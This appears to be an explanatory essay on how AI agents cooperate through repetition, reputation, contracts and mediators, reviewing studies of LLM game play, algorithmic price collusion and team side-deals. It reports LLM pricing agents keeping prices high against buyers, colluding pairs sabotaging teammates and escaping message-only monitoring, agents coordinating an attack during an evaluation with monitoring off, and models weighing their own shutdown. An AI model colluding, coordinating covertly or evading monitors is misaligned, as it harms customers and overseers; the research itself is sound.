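Suppose the two traders deal with each other repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability δ (delta) that another follows. Each cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so a trader who keeps cooperating can expect 2/(1 − δ) in total. A trader who defects at the start gets 3 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

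2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. If δ is 0.8, the traders expect five rounds, and cooperating is worth 10 compared with 7 for defecting. They must not know which round is the last. If they did, they would both defect in it, which would remove the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

Reputation lets new partners punish a trader for defecting against someone else. If every later partner sees the defection and defects in return, the payoffs are the same as when the same two traders meet repeatedly. If only a share p of later partners see the record, the defector gets 1 from those who see it and 3 from those who don't, and the condition for sustaining cooperation becomes pδ ≥ 1/2. With δ at 0.8, at least 62.5 per cent of later partners must see the record.

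Reputation is also hard to use because someone who punishes a cheat by defecting gets a defection on her own record. Anyone who sees only the defection will punish her too. To tell a punisher from a cheat, people need to know whom she defected against and how that person had behaved.

A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose both traders sign an agreement that whoever defects pays the other 1.5. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, because the two penalties cancel out. Cooperating is better in both cases, as it is with any penalty above 1, so both traders cooperate and neither pays the penalty.

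Payments can also reward someone who would otherwise gain nothing by cooperating, as in Coase's bargains, but the parties need to agree on the terms. The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that players in the prisoner's dilemma don't end up cooperating when each promises payments without the other's consent.

A mediator is a third party, possibly a program, to which the traders can delegate their decisions. Its plan is public. If both traders delegate, it cooperates on behalf of both, and if only one does, it defects on that trader's behalf. The table shows A's payoff.

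| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse for A than making the choice itself, and it is better when B delegates too.

None of this requires the traders to care about each other. But repetition and reputation need an accurate record of who did what, a contract needs someone to collect the penalty, and a mediator needs both traders' trust.

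### Language models under each mechanism

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can use these mechanisms. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and matched six models with one another in four social dilemmas. One was the prisoner's dilemma with the traders' payoffs, and another was a short traveller's dilemma with numbers from 2 to 5. The third was a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. The fourth was a public goods game, in which three players each keep a point or contribute it, and every contribution gives half a point to each player.

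The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and older GPT-4o, a small open Qwen model, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which counted as two models because it played both with and without reasoning. With repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the agents saw the last three rounds. With contracts and mediation, each agent proposed a contract or a mediator's plan, all the agents voted, and each then decided whether to accept the winning contract or delegate to the winning mediator.

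Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers an outcome to some Nash equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism creates an equilibrium in which the players get that outcome's payoffs. For repetition and reputation, this holds if further rounds are likely enough. In the new equilibrium, each player would have reason to carry out any threat it made. For reputation, the proof covers the version in which agents also see the histories of a partner's past partners.

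The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but it doesn't show that agents will choose it. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. For example, if nobody else will sign a contract, one agent's signature achieves nothing.

In the results, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
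|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with past partners' records | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, the recent models nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and even it kept its point in about 80 per cent of cases in the public goods game. The recent models defected whether or not they reasoned, although the 2025 studies had linked selfish play to reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that models defect even without reasoning because companies now train all their models on reasoning that earlier models wrote out.

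Contracts recovered about 80 per cent of what the agents could gain by cooperating. The ranking of the other mechanisms is less certain, because the reported margins are ±0.14 for repetition and ±0.08 for mediation. Each combination of models and rules ran only three times, so the averages are more reliable than any single match.

Tewolde, writing on the Cooperative AI Foundation's website, suggests that contracts and mediators did well because they are easy to understand. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator, an agent only has to decide whether to delegate. One well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as keeping the point, whatever the others did.

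When cooperation depends on reputation, an agent has to interpret its partner's history and guess what the partner will do next. The models expressed uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies in 58 per cent of their reasoning under this mechanism. They punished defection, defecting in 80 to 100 per cent of cases against a partner who had just defected. However, they didn't reward cooperation, and cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history.

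In additional tests, reputation worked better when the agents saw fewer past rounds. It also worked better when further rounds were less likely, although in theory this should make cooperation harder. The models therefore don't seem to have used reputation the way the theory describes. Tewolde cautions that the study tested particular versions of each mechanism, and that reputation might do better if agents could first agree on a norm for judging each other's records.

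Results can also be unequal even when the average is good. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138, Claude 0.557 and GPT-4o 0.450. Universal cooperation gives the highest possible total in all four games, so a score above 1 means other players got less than their cooperative payoff. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games. A contract can therefore prevent waste and still leave one user's agent with a poor share.

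### When users switch to the agents that do best

Users will probably abandon agents that earn them less. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of each model and letting the more successful ones spread over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, GPT-4o disappeared and the average score fell almost to zero. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the score rose almost to 1.

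Selection among the traders can favor either defection or cooperation, depending on how many rounds each pair expects to play. Suppose half of all traders always defect, and the other half cooperate until their partner defects. If each pair meets once, the cooperative traders average 1 and the defectors 2, so defectors spread. If each pair expects five rounds, a cooperative trader gets 10 from another cooperative trader and 4 from a defector, or 7 on average. A defector gets 7 from a cooperative trader and 5 from another defector, or 6 on average. Cooperation now spreads because the cooperative traders gain so much from one another.

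This qualifies the warning that selection will make agents more aggressive, since the outcome depends on the rules under which they compete. The outcome also depends on the initial mix of agents. In the five-round example, the cooperative traders do better only if they make up more than a quarter of the population. Below that, they meet each other too rarely, and the defectors take over. The near-perfect scores in *CoopEval* come from a population that began with equal shares of six models, so they are weak evidence that a mechanism could restore cooperation in a market where almost everyone already cheats.

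### Contracts with gaps

The games in *CoopEval* have so few moves that a contract can cover all of them. Real contracts leave gaps. Hadfield and Koh point out that people fill these with shared norms and with informal agreements, which they keep because they value the continuing relationship. It is unclear how to build AI agents that can do this.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that negotiate contracts for a longer task. Two copies of the same model each cross a 16-square board, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so an agent may need its partner's help. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for each remaining chip.

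The agents could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing enforced these promises. On average they broke 32 per cent of them, either on purpose or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for a small Qwen model.

In one version, the agents could first negotiate a contract listing the squares each would pay for. Software then transferred the chips, and an agent that couldn't pay lost all its points. With these contracts, the pairs' combined score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

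In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and a separate language model decided whether the agreement covered each move. On boards where both agents needed help, they both reached the goal in 79 per cent of games with the precise contract, 61 per cent with no contract and 46 per cent with the ordinary-language contract.

The precise contracts were no more complete than the ordinary-language ones. Both covered about 2.6 squares per game, although these boards required four chips to change hands. But the agents proposed 3.0 further exchanges per game under a precise contract, compared with 1.4 under an ordinary-language one. When they declined a trade under an ordinary-language contract, they cited the contract as their reason 94 per cent of the time, even though it was insufficient. An incomplete agreement can thus be worse than none if the agents treat it as complete.

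On some boards, one agent could finish alone while the other needed help. The precise contracts raised the weaker agent's score by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to the stronger agent's. This is encouraging for people with less bargaining power, but a stronger party that gains nothing from a contract has little reason to sign it. A third kind of contract, which let agents transfer points instead of paying for squares, was harsher, and on 39 per cent of the unequal boards only one agent was due any points from the other.

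Wyse and colleagues used six models, several of them small, and in most cases ran each board once. The agents always faced copies of themselves and never met again. Enforcement was automatic, apart from the judging model's decisions, and the agents paid nothing for it.

### Cooperation between similar agents

Two agents might cooperate without any contract if each expects the other to reason as it does. Suppose trader A assigns probability s to B making the same choice as A. If A cooperates, it expects a payoff of 2s. If it defects, it expects s + 3(1 − s), or 3 − 2s. Cooperating looks better when s is above 3/4. This treats A's own choice as evidence about B's, a step some philosophers reject.

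*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested this idea by giving nine models a score for how similar they were to the other player. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma generally rose with the score, but the effect varied greatly across models. Models from the Gemini, Grok and Qwen families cooperated even when the researchers said only that a score existed but was unavailable. With more than two players, similarity rarely produced cooperation.

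The models also seem to have relied on the score without good reason. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's summary, they behaved much the same whether the score came from a meaningful test of strategy or from a random control. They also tended to overestimate their similarity to other models. If A estimates s at 0.9 when it is really 0.6, A cooperates and gets 1.2 on average, although defecting would have earned 1.8. Someone who could fake a similarity score could exploit this.

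In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) asked why models cooperate, since concern for others and calculated self-interest can produce the same behaviour. In their simulation, an agent earns credits by doing tasks, pays 10 credits per round for upkeep, and shuts down permanently if its balance falls below zero. The agent chooses between packages that set pay or tasks for both itself and another model. The researchers varied how they described the other model and whether future partners would see the agent's choices.

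OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for the other model as highly as its own when the prompt described that model as its "continuation", as a "fork" of itself or as having similar goals. It usually accepted its own shutdown if a continuation would receive 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. The two descriptions differed only in that word, so the difference in its choices can't reflect how similar the other model was.

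GPT-5.6 Sol gave more to other models when its choices became public, as one would expect of an agent that cares about its reputation. GLM 5.3, an open model, did the same for models less like itself. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every partner, even when this meant its own shutdown, and making its choices public made little difference. It was less generous to a model described in the prompt as spending its spare credits on video games. Reputation may therefore help discipline some agents and be unnecessary for others, though an agent that is generous regardless of incentives may need protection from those that are not.

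Perrault and Wilder warn against using these results to predict behaviour elsewhere, because small changes in the task's framing could change what the models did. The models also sometimes recognised the test, and GLM 5.3 mentioned in 19 per cent of its ordinary responses that the situation might be artificial. The study does show why seeing an agent cooperate once is not enough to predict whether it will keep cooperating. An agent that helps its copies because they share its goals should stop when their goals diverge, while one that cares about the copies themselves should continue.

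### What an open market lacks

In all these experiments, the software recorded which agent made each move. An open market has no such record unless someone creates one. People have legal names, and companies must register before they can sue or be sued. Hadfield and Koh trace this kind of identification to ancient states such as Qin in China, which imposed surnames in the fourth century BC to collect taxes. They argue that AI agents will need a similar system.

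Without a lasting identity, an agent that cheats can return under a new name. In the reputation example, the share of partners who know about the defection falls to zero, and an agent gains more by defecting than by cooperating, however many rounds follow. *Cooperative Infrastructure*, a page of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, suggests that governments could issue agent IDs. Agents could then refuse to deal with others that have no ID or a bad history, so the state would not have to punish every offence itself.

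Giving agents IDs leaves open what their records should contain. A permanent blacklist would be harsh on an agent that broke one contract by accident. Long records may also concentrate trade on a few well-established agents, because newcomers have no history. But if agents can erase or falsify their records, cooperation may collapse. An operator can also put a different model behind the same name, and then the old record may be of little use in predicting how the agent will behave.

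Enforcement in the experiments was nearly perfect. If a court catches and fines a defector only with probability q, the expected penalty is q times the fine, and it must exceed 1 to deter defection in the traders' game. A fine of 1.5 therefore works only if the court catches and fines defectors more than two-thirds of the time. It also fails if the court can seize only 0.5 from the agent.

Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to assign liability for what an AI agent does. One is to register every agent to a person or company that is liable for its actions. However, the law seldom holds people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent, and a user who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may foresee very little. The other is to treat agents somewhat like companies, which can be sued in their own name. Agents would then need their own assets to pay damages.

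A market also needs a way to settle disputes about what happened. If a buyer says the goods were worse than promised and the seller denies it, somebody has to examine the goods and the agreement before collecting a penalty. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't require this step, because anyone can see who defected. Wyse and colleagues' judging model did a simple version of this job by deciding whether a single move fell under an agreement it could read in full.

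The experiments made cooperation easier in other ways too. Agents in *CoopEval* knew everyone's payoffs, so they could calculate a sufficient penalty. When buyers and sellers have private information, a worthwhile deal can fail before there is anything to enforce. The games had only two or three players. In an agreement among 100 strangers, any one of them can refuse to join and benefit from the others' restraint. No one had trained an agent specifically to exploit the mechanisms, and Tewolde and colleagues leave that test to future research. The games also left out people outside the agreement, whom rivals can harm by using the same contracts to form a cartel.

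### Who might supply the missing parts

A platform where agents meet could supply much of this at once by identifying agents, holding their money and deciding disputes, as online marketplaces do for people. But according to the foundation's course page, whoever controls such a platform may not be motivated to promote cooperation. For example, the owner of a marketplace that earns more from advertising than from fair trades might not want agents to learn which sellers cheat.

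Public bodies are at an early stage. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, from September 2026, introduces proposals from a Paris workshop that the foundation held with the Brookings Institution, an American policy research organisation. The memo calls for standard agent IDs, model registries, tests of how agents interact, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, and incident reporting systems. It also recommends using liability, insurance and procurement standards to reward responsible behaviour.

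These proposals match the gaps fairly well. For example, IDs would support reputation, and insurance could ensure there is money to pay for harm. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet*, the workshop involved 40 experts, and a follow-up seminar would consider which actors are best placed to carry out each action.

Today's main protocols for AI agents let an agent use tools (MCP, the Model Context Protocol) or delegate tasks to other agents (A2A, Agent-to-Agent). Qian, Fang and Li (2026) argue in *MPAC* that both assume a single principal with authority over every agent, and so provide no way to settle disputes between agents that answer to different people. They propose a protocol for agents with different principals.

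Under MPAC, each agent identifies itself and announces what it plans to change before changing anything. A program called the coordinator compares the plans and reports any overlap. The agents can then state their positions, and if they still disagree, they can refer the dispute to an arbiter. If nobody resolves it in time, the coordinator blocks further changes to the disputed part. In one demonstration, two engineers' agents planned to edit the same login code, one to fix a security fault and the other to tidy up duplicated code. They agreed that the security fix should go first.

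In a test with three agents reviewing a change to a program, MPAC reduced the total time from 132 to 27 seconds. That was a single run, and the agents in the baseline worked one after another, so much of the saving may come from letting them work at the same time. All the agents in these demonstrations ran on Claude, and nothing suggests that their users had seriously conflicting interests.

MPAC offers a procedure for disputes, and its strictest setting rejects agents that appoint themselves arbiter. However, it assumes that the coordinator is honest and leaves others to issue identities. Qian and colleagues say they have not worked out how the protocol would handle a participant that deliberately lies about the state of the shared work. They also list verifying signatures and establishing trust between organisations as unsolved.

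## When cooperation among agents harms other people

A contract that stops two traders from cheating each other works equally well for two shops that want to stop undercutting each other. This table adds the customers' payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating now means keeping prices high.

| | Seller A | Seller B | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep prices high | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
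| Both compete | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

When the sellers compete instead of cooperating, they lose 2 in total and the buyers gain 4, so the total for everyone rises from 4 to 6. The buyers gain more than the sellers lose because lower prices lead to extra purchases by people who value the goods at more than the production cost but less than the high price. A test that counted only the sellers, as *CoopEval* counts only its players, would give high prices a score of 1 and competition a score of 0.

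### How a pricing program learns to keep prices high

Sellers who agree on a price usually break the law, but pricing programs can reach high prices without any agreement. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed this in simulated markets with Q-learning, a simple learning method.

A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates. Each row is a situation, such as the prices both sellers charged last time, and each column is a price the program could charge now. The cell holds an estimate of the total profit that would follow, with later profits counting for less. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random. It then updates one cell:

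new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on the next round. Suppose δ is 0.8 and both programs have been keeping prices high, which is worth 10 if it continues. One program wrongly estimates that undercutting is worth 12. It undercuts and earns 3, but its rival then cuts its price too, which leaves a situation worth only 5. If α is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (3 + 0.8 × 5) = 11.5. After five such updates, the estimate falls below 10 and the program goes back to the high price.

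The programs in the study typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. If one cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and both then gradually returned to the old price. Collusion was still substantial with three or four sellers.

The punishment matters because high prices alone don't prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which programs with no memory restricted output even more than programs that could remember. Programs without memory can't punish anyone, so they had probably failed to learn their best strategy. A company would soon replace a program like that, but it has no reason to replace one that keeps prices high because undercutting would be unprofitable.

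### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market also predates language-model agents. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, describe the method in a 2023 article with the same main title.

The researchers didn't know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in measures of each station's pricing, such as how often it changed its prices and how fast it responded to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks, which was true of about 20 per cent of stations. A station might adopt the software because its business was already changing. To allow for this, the researchers based their estimates on how widely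 each station's brand had adopted it, which probably reflects decisions at headquarters.

Adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent. In areas with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 per cent higher where all of them had adopted than where none had. If a station earned 8 cents a litre, a 40 per cent increase would add 3.2 cents, or €1.60 for a 50-litre tank. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because an earlier working paper by Assad estimated increases of 9 per cent overall and 28 per cent where both stations in a two-station area adopted.

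The effect on margins was much smaller for stations with no local competitor, which counts against the explanation that the software raised margins by predicting demand better, without weakening competition. Where all stations had adopted the software, they became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any particular company. They also couldn't tell whether neighbouring stations used the same software, which might pool the stations' data.

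German law requires fuel stations to disclose their prices. This helps drivers compare prices, but it also lets every pricing program monitor its rivals perfectly. The kind of record that lets honest traders avoid cheats can also help sellers catch anyone who undercuts them.

### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each unit costs 1 to make. Two sellers who consider only the current round would charge 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92. The agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or price wars. They could see each other's past prices but had no other way to communicate.

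Over 300 rounds, the agents reached prices well above 1.47 under both instructions tested. They charged less when the instructions added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, but still averaged about 1.69. Telling them to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which in theory should make collusion harder, had almost no effect on prices.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers returned to earlier points in the games and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, whereas sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Concern about price wars therefore contributes to the high prices, but these effects are too small to explain most of the increase.

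The tendency has persisted in newer models. In February 2026, pairs of GPT-5.2 agents charged an average price of 1.79, which was 22 per cent above the competitive price and raised the sellers' margin per unit from 0.47 to 0.79. A shopkeeper who uses such an agent may not know this is happening. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not.

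*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where sellers should find it harder to keep prices high. The goods are identical and every buyer goes to the cheaper seller, so competition should push prices close to cost. Most of the ordinary learning programs in the study ended up with prices near that level, but language-model agents kept prices high if they set a new price every round after seeing the full price history, including their rival's prices.

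Other agents planned 25 or 50 rounds at a time from a summary of past results. When two of these competed, their prices moved towards the competitive level. In some mixed markets, one agent held a high price while the other sold just below it, and both prices stayed above cost. An inspector who checked only the model and its instructions would therefore miss much of what determines prices.

### How well collusion survives outside the laboratory

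Sceptics point out that Q-learning programs need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need 57 years to complete 500,000 rounds, and a competitor could exploit its program in the meantime. Language models avoid this problem because they are already trained. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two similar agents settled on a high price after an average of 195 rounds, or about eight days of hourly changes.

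The sceptics' other objection is that real competitors differ from one another and don't stay the same. Keppo and colleagues tested the first part of this. In their theoretical model, two sellers can sustain a high price only if each gives the next round a weight of at least

δ = (u − h) / (u − h + ρ(h − c)),

where u is the profit from undercutting, h is the profit when both keep prices high, c is the profit when both compete, and ρ is the chance that the other seller detects undercutting. With the payoffs in the sellers' table and 3 for undercutting, this is 1/(1 + ρ). If sellers always detect undercutting, δ must be at least 0.5, as for the two traders, but if they detect it only a quarter of the time, it must be at least 0.8.

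The experiments used an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with ten runs for each combination of sellers. "Patient" agents had instructions to value future profits highly.

| Sellers | Price above 1.47 |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one that considers only the current round | 10% |
| One agent that sees its rival's past prices, one that doesn't | 7% |
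| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2% or 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers weakened collusion considerably, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one followed.

The results for three to five sellers are less reassuring than they look, because 1.47 is the competitive price for two sellers. With the study's standard settings, its demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.31 for five sellers, and the agents charged about 15 per cent more. Three sellers reached 2.00, the formula's price for a monopolist owning all three.

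The sceptics are therefore partly right. Tests with two copies of one model probably overstate how much collusion would occur in a market with many different sellers. The sellers in each test market also stayed the same throughout, whereas a new shop could enter a real market and undercut them. Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that language-model pricing is too recent for there to be much public data from real markets. But real competitors may choose the same popular model, and some agents that could talk to each other, as in Vending-Bench Arena, have openly agreed on prices.

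Current law is poorly suited to collusion without communication. Clark and Ershov explain that in most jurisdictions a company doesn't break competition law by independently adopting pricing software. They suggest that authorities could test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag those that punish price cuts. Bichler and colleagues' results imply that such a test would have to reproduce how the seller uses the model, including what data the model receives and how often it sets prices.

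### Side deals within a team

Agents can also collude against their own teammates. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents with a shared task, such as transferring hospital patients, assigning software jobs or scheduling meetings. It compared teams in which two members had a private channel with teams that had only a public one.

The researchers measured collusion in actions and messages. For actions, they used regret, which is how much better an agent could have done by acting differently while the others' actions stayed the same. The pair's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the pair, so if the others average 0.3 and the pair 0.1, the advantage is 0.2. Another language model scored the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

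| Change compared with no private channel | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Message score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

*COLOSSEUM* says that most models tend to collude even with ordinary instructions, but the count of 11 out of 19 is weak evidence for this. If a private channel made no difference and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about a third of the time. The result for pairs instructed to collude is much stronger, because by the same calculation 15 or more would rise only about 1 per cent of the time. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel.

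The harm a colluding pair could do depended on its members' jobs. In the hospital, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims more reliably than pairs of department agents. When told to sabotage the team even at their own expense, pairs with the resource agent raised the team's overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.3, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 in the other conditions with such pairs.

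Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then chose harmless actions, and others gained an advantage without sending any suspicious messages. Monitoring therefore has to cover both messages and actions. Auditing the private channel significantly reduced collusion, as did checking agents' claims instead of accepting them on trust.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that the agents were supposed to work independently and that OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring for the evaluation. The agents all belonged to one developer, so the incident is evidence of unwanted coordination and not of conflict among principals.

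### Exclusion and coercion

Dafoe and colleagues warned in 2020 that greater skill at cooperation could bring exclusion and coercion as well as collusion. Agents can exclude others without any hostility towards them. Suppose three companies' delivery trucks arrive at a loading bay together, and each takes 20 minutes to unload. If the order is random, each waits 20 minutes on average. If two of the companies' agents agree always to let each other go ahead of the third, those two companies wait 10 minutes on average and the third waits 40. The total wait is still 60 minutes, so the agreement only shifts waiting time from the two companies to the third.

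Coercion is harder to separate from useful cooperation, because agents that can make credible promises can also make credible threats, like the one in Clifton's game. Suppose a shop earns 10 if it is alone in a street, 5 if it shares the street with a newcomer and 1 if it fights a price war. The newcomer gains 3 by opening if there is no price war and loses 2 if there is. The newcomer would normally open, because the shop earns more by sharing the street than by fighting. But if the shop first hands its pricing to a program that will start a price war if the newcomer opens, and that nobody can stop, the newcomer stays away. The shop keeps its 10, and customers lose the benefit of competition.

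A promise to pay works the same way. Once a buyer has the goods, he would do better by keeping his money, so a cautious seller ships only if a program will release the payment even if the buyer no longer wants to pay. In both cases, the program commits someone to an action he would later prefer to avoid, and this changes what the other party does. Software that can enforce "if you ship, I will pay" can therefore also enforce "if you open, I will start a price war".

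The two commitments differ in how they affect the other party. The seller is better off because the buyer can bind himself, while the newcomer gets 0 instead of 3. One safeguard would be to enforce a commitment only if the other party signs it, since the seller would sign and the newcomer would refuse.

### Who gains, who pays and who agreed

Requiring signatures would not stop a price cartel, because both sellers would willingly sign. To judge an arrangement between agents, we therefore need to ask who gains, who loses, and whether those who lose agreed to it. In the sellers' table, the sellers gain a total of 2, while the buyers lose 4 without their agreement.

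These questions also apply when nobody made an agreement. Each petrol station may have bought its software independently, and each shopkeeper may have asked an agent only to maximise profit. An investigator may find no agreement among the sellers, but can still measure what customers pay.

Harm to someone who didn't agree is not always a reason to stop an arrangement. Suppose two bakers share a delivery van, cut their prices and take customers from a third. The third baker loses money and never agreed to this, but he isn't entitled to protection from cheaper bread. If the two bakers instead secretly agreed to keep prices high, they would harm customers who are entitled to have them compete.
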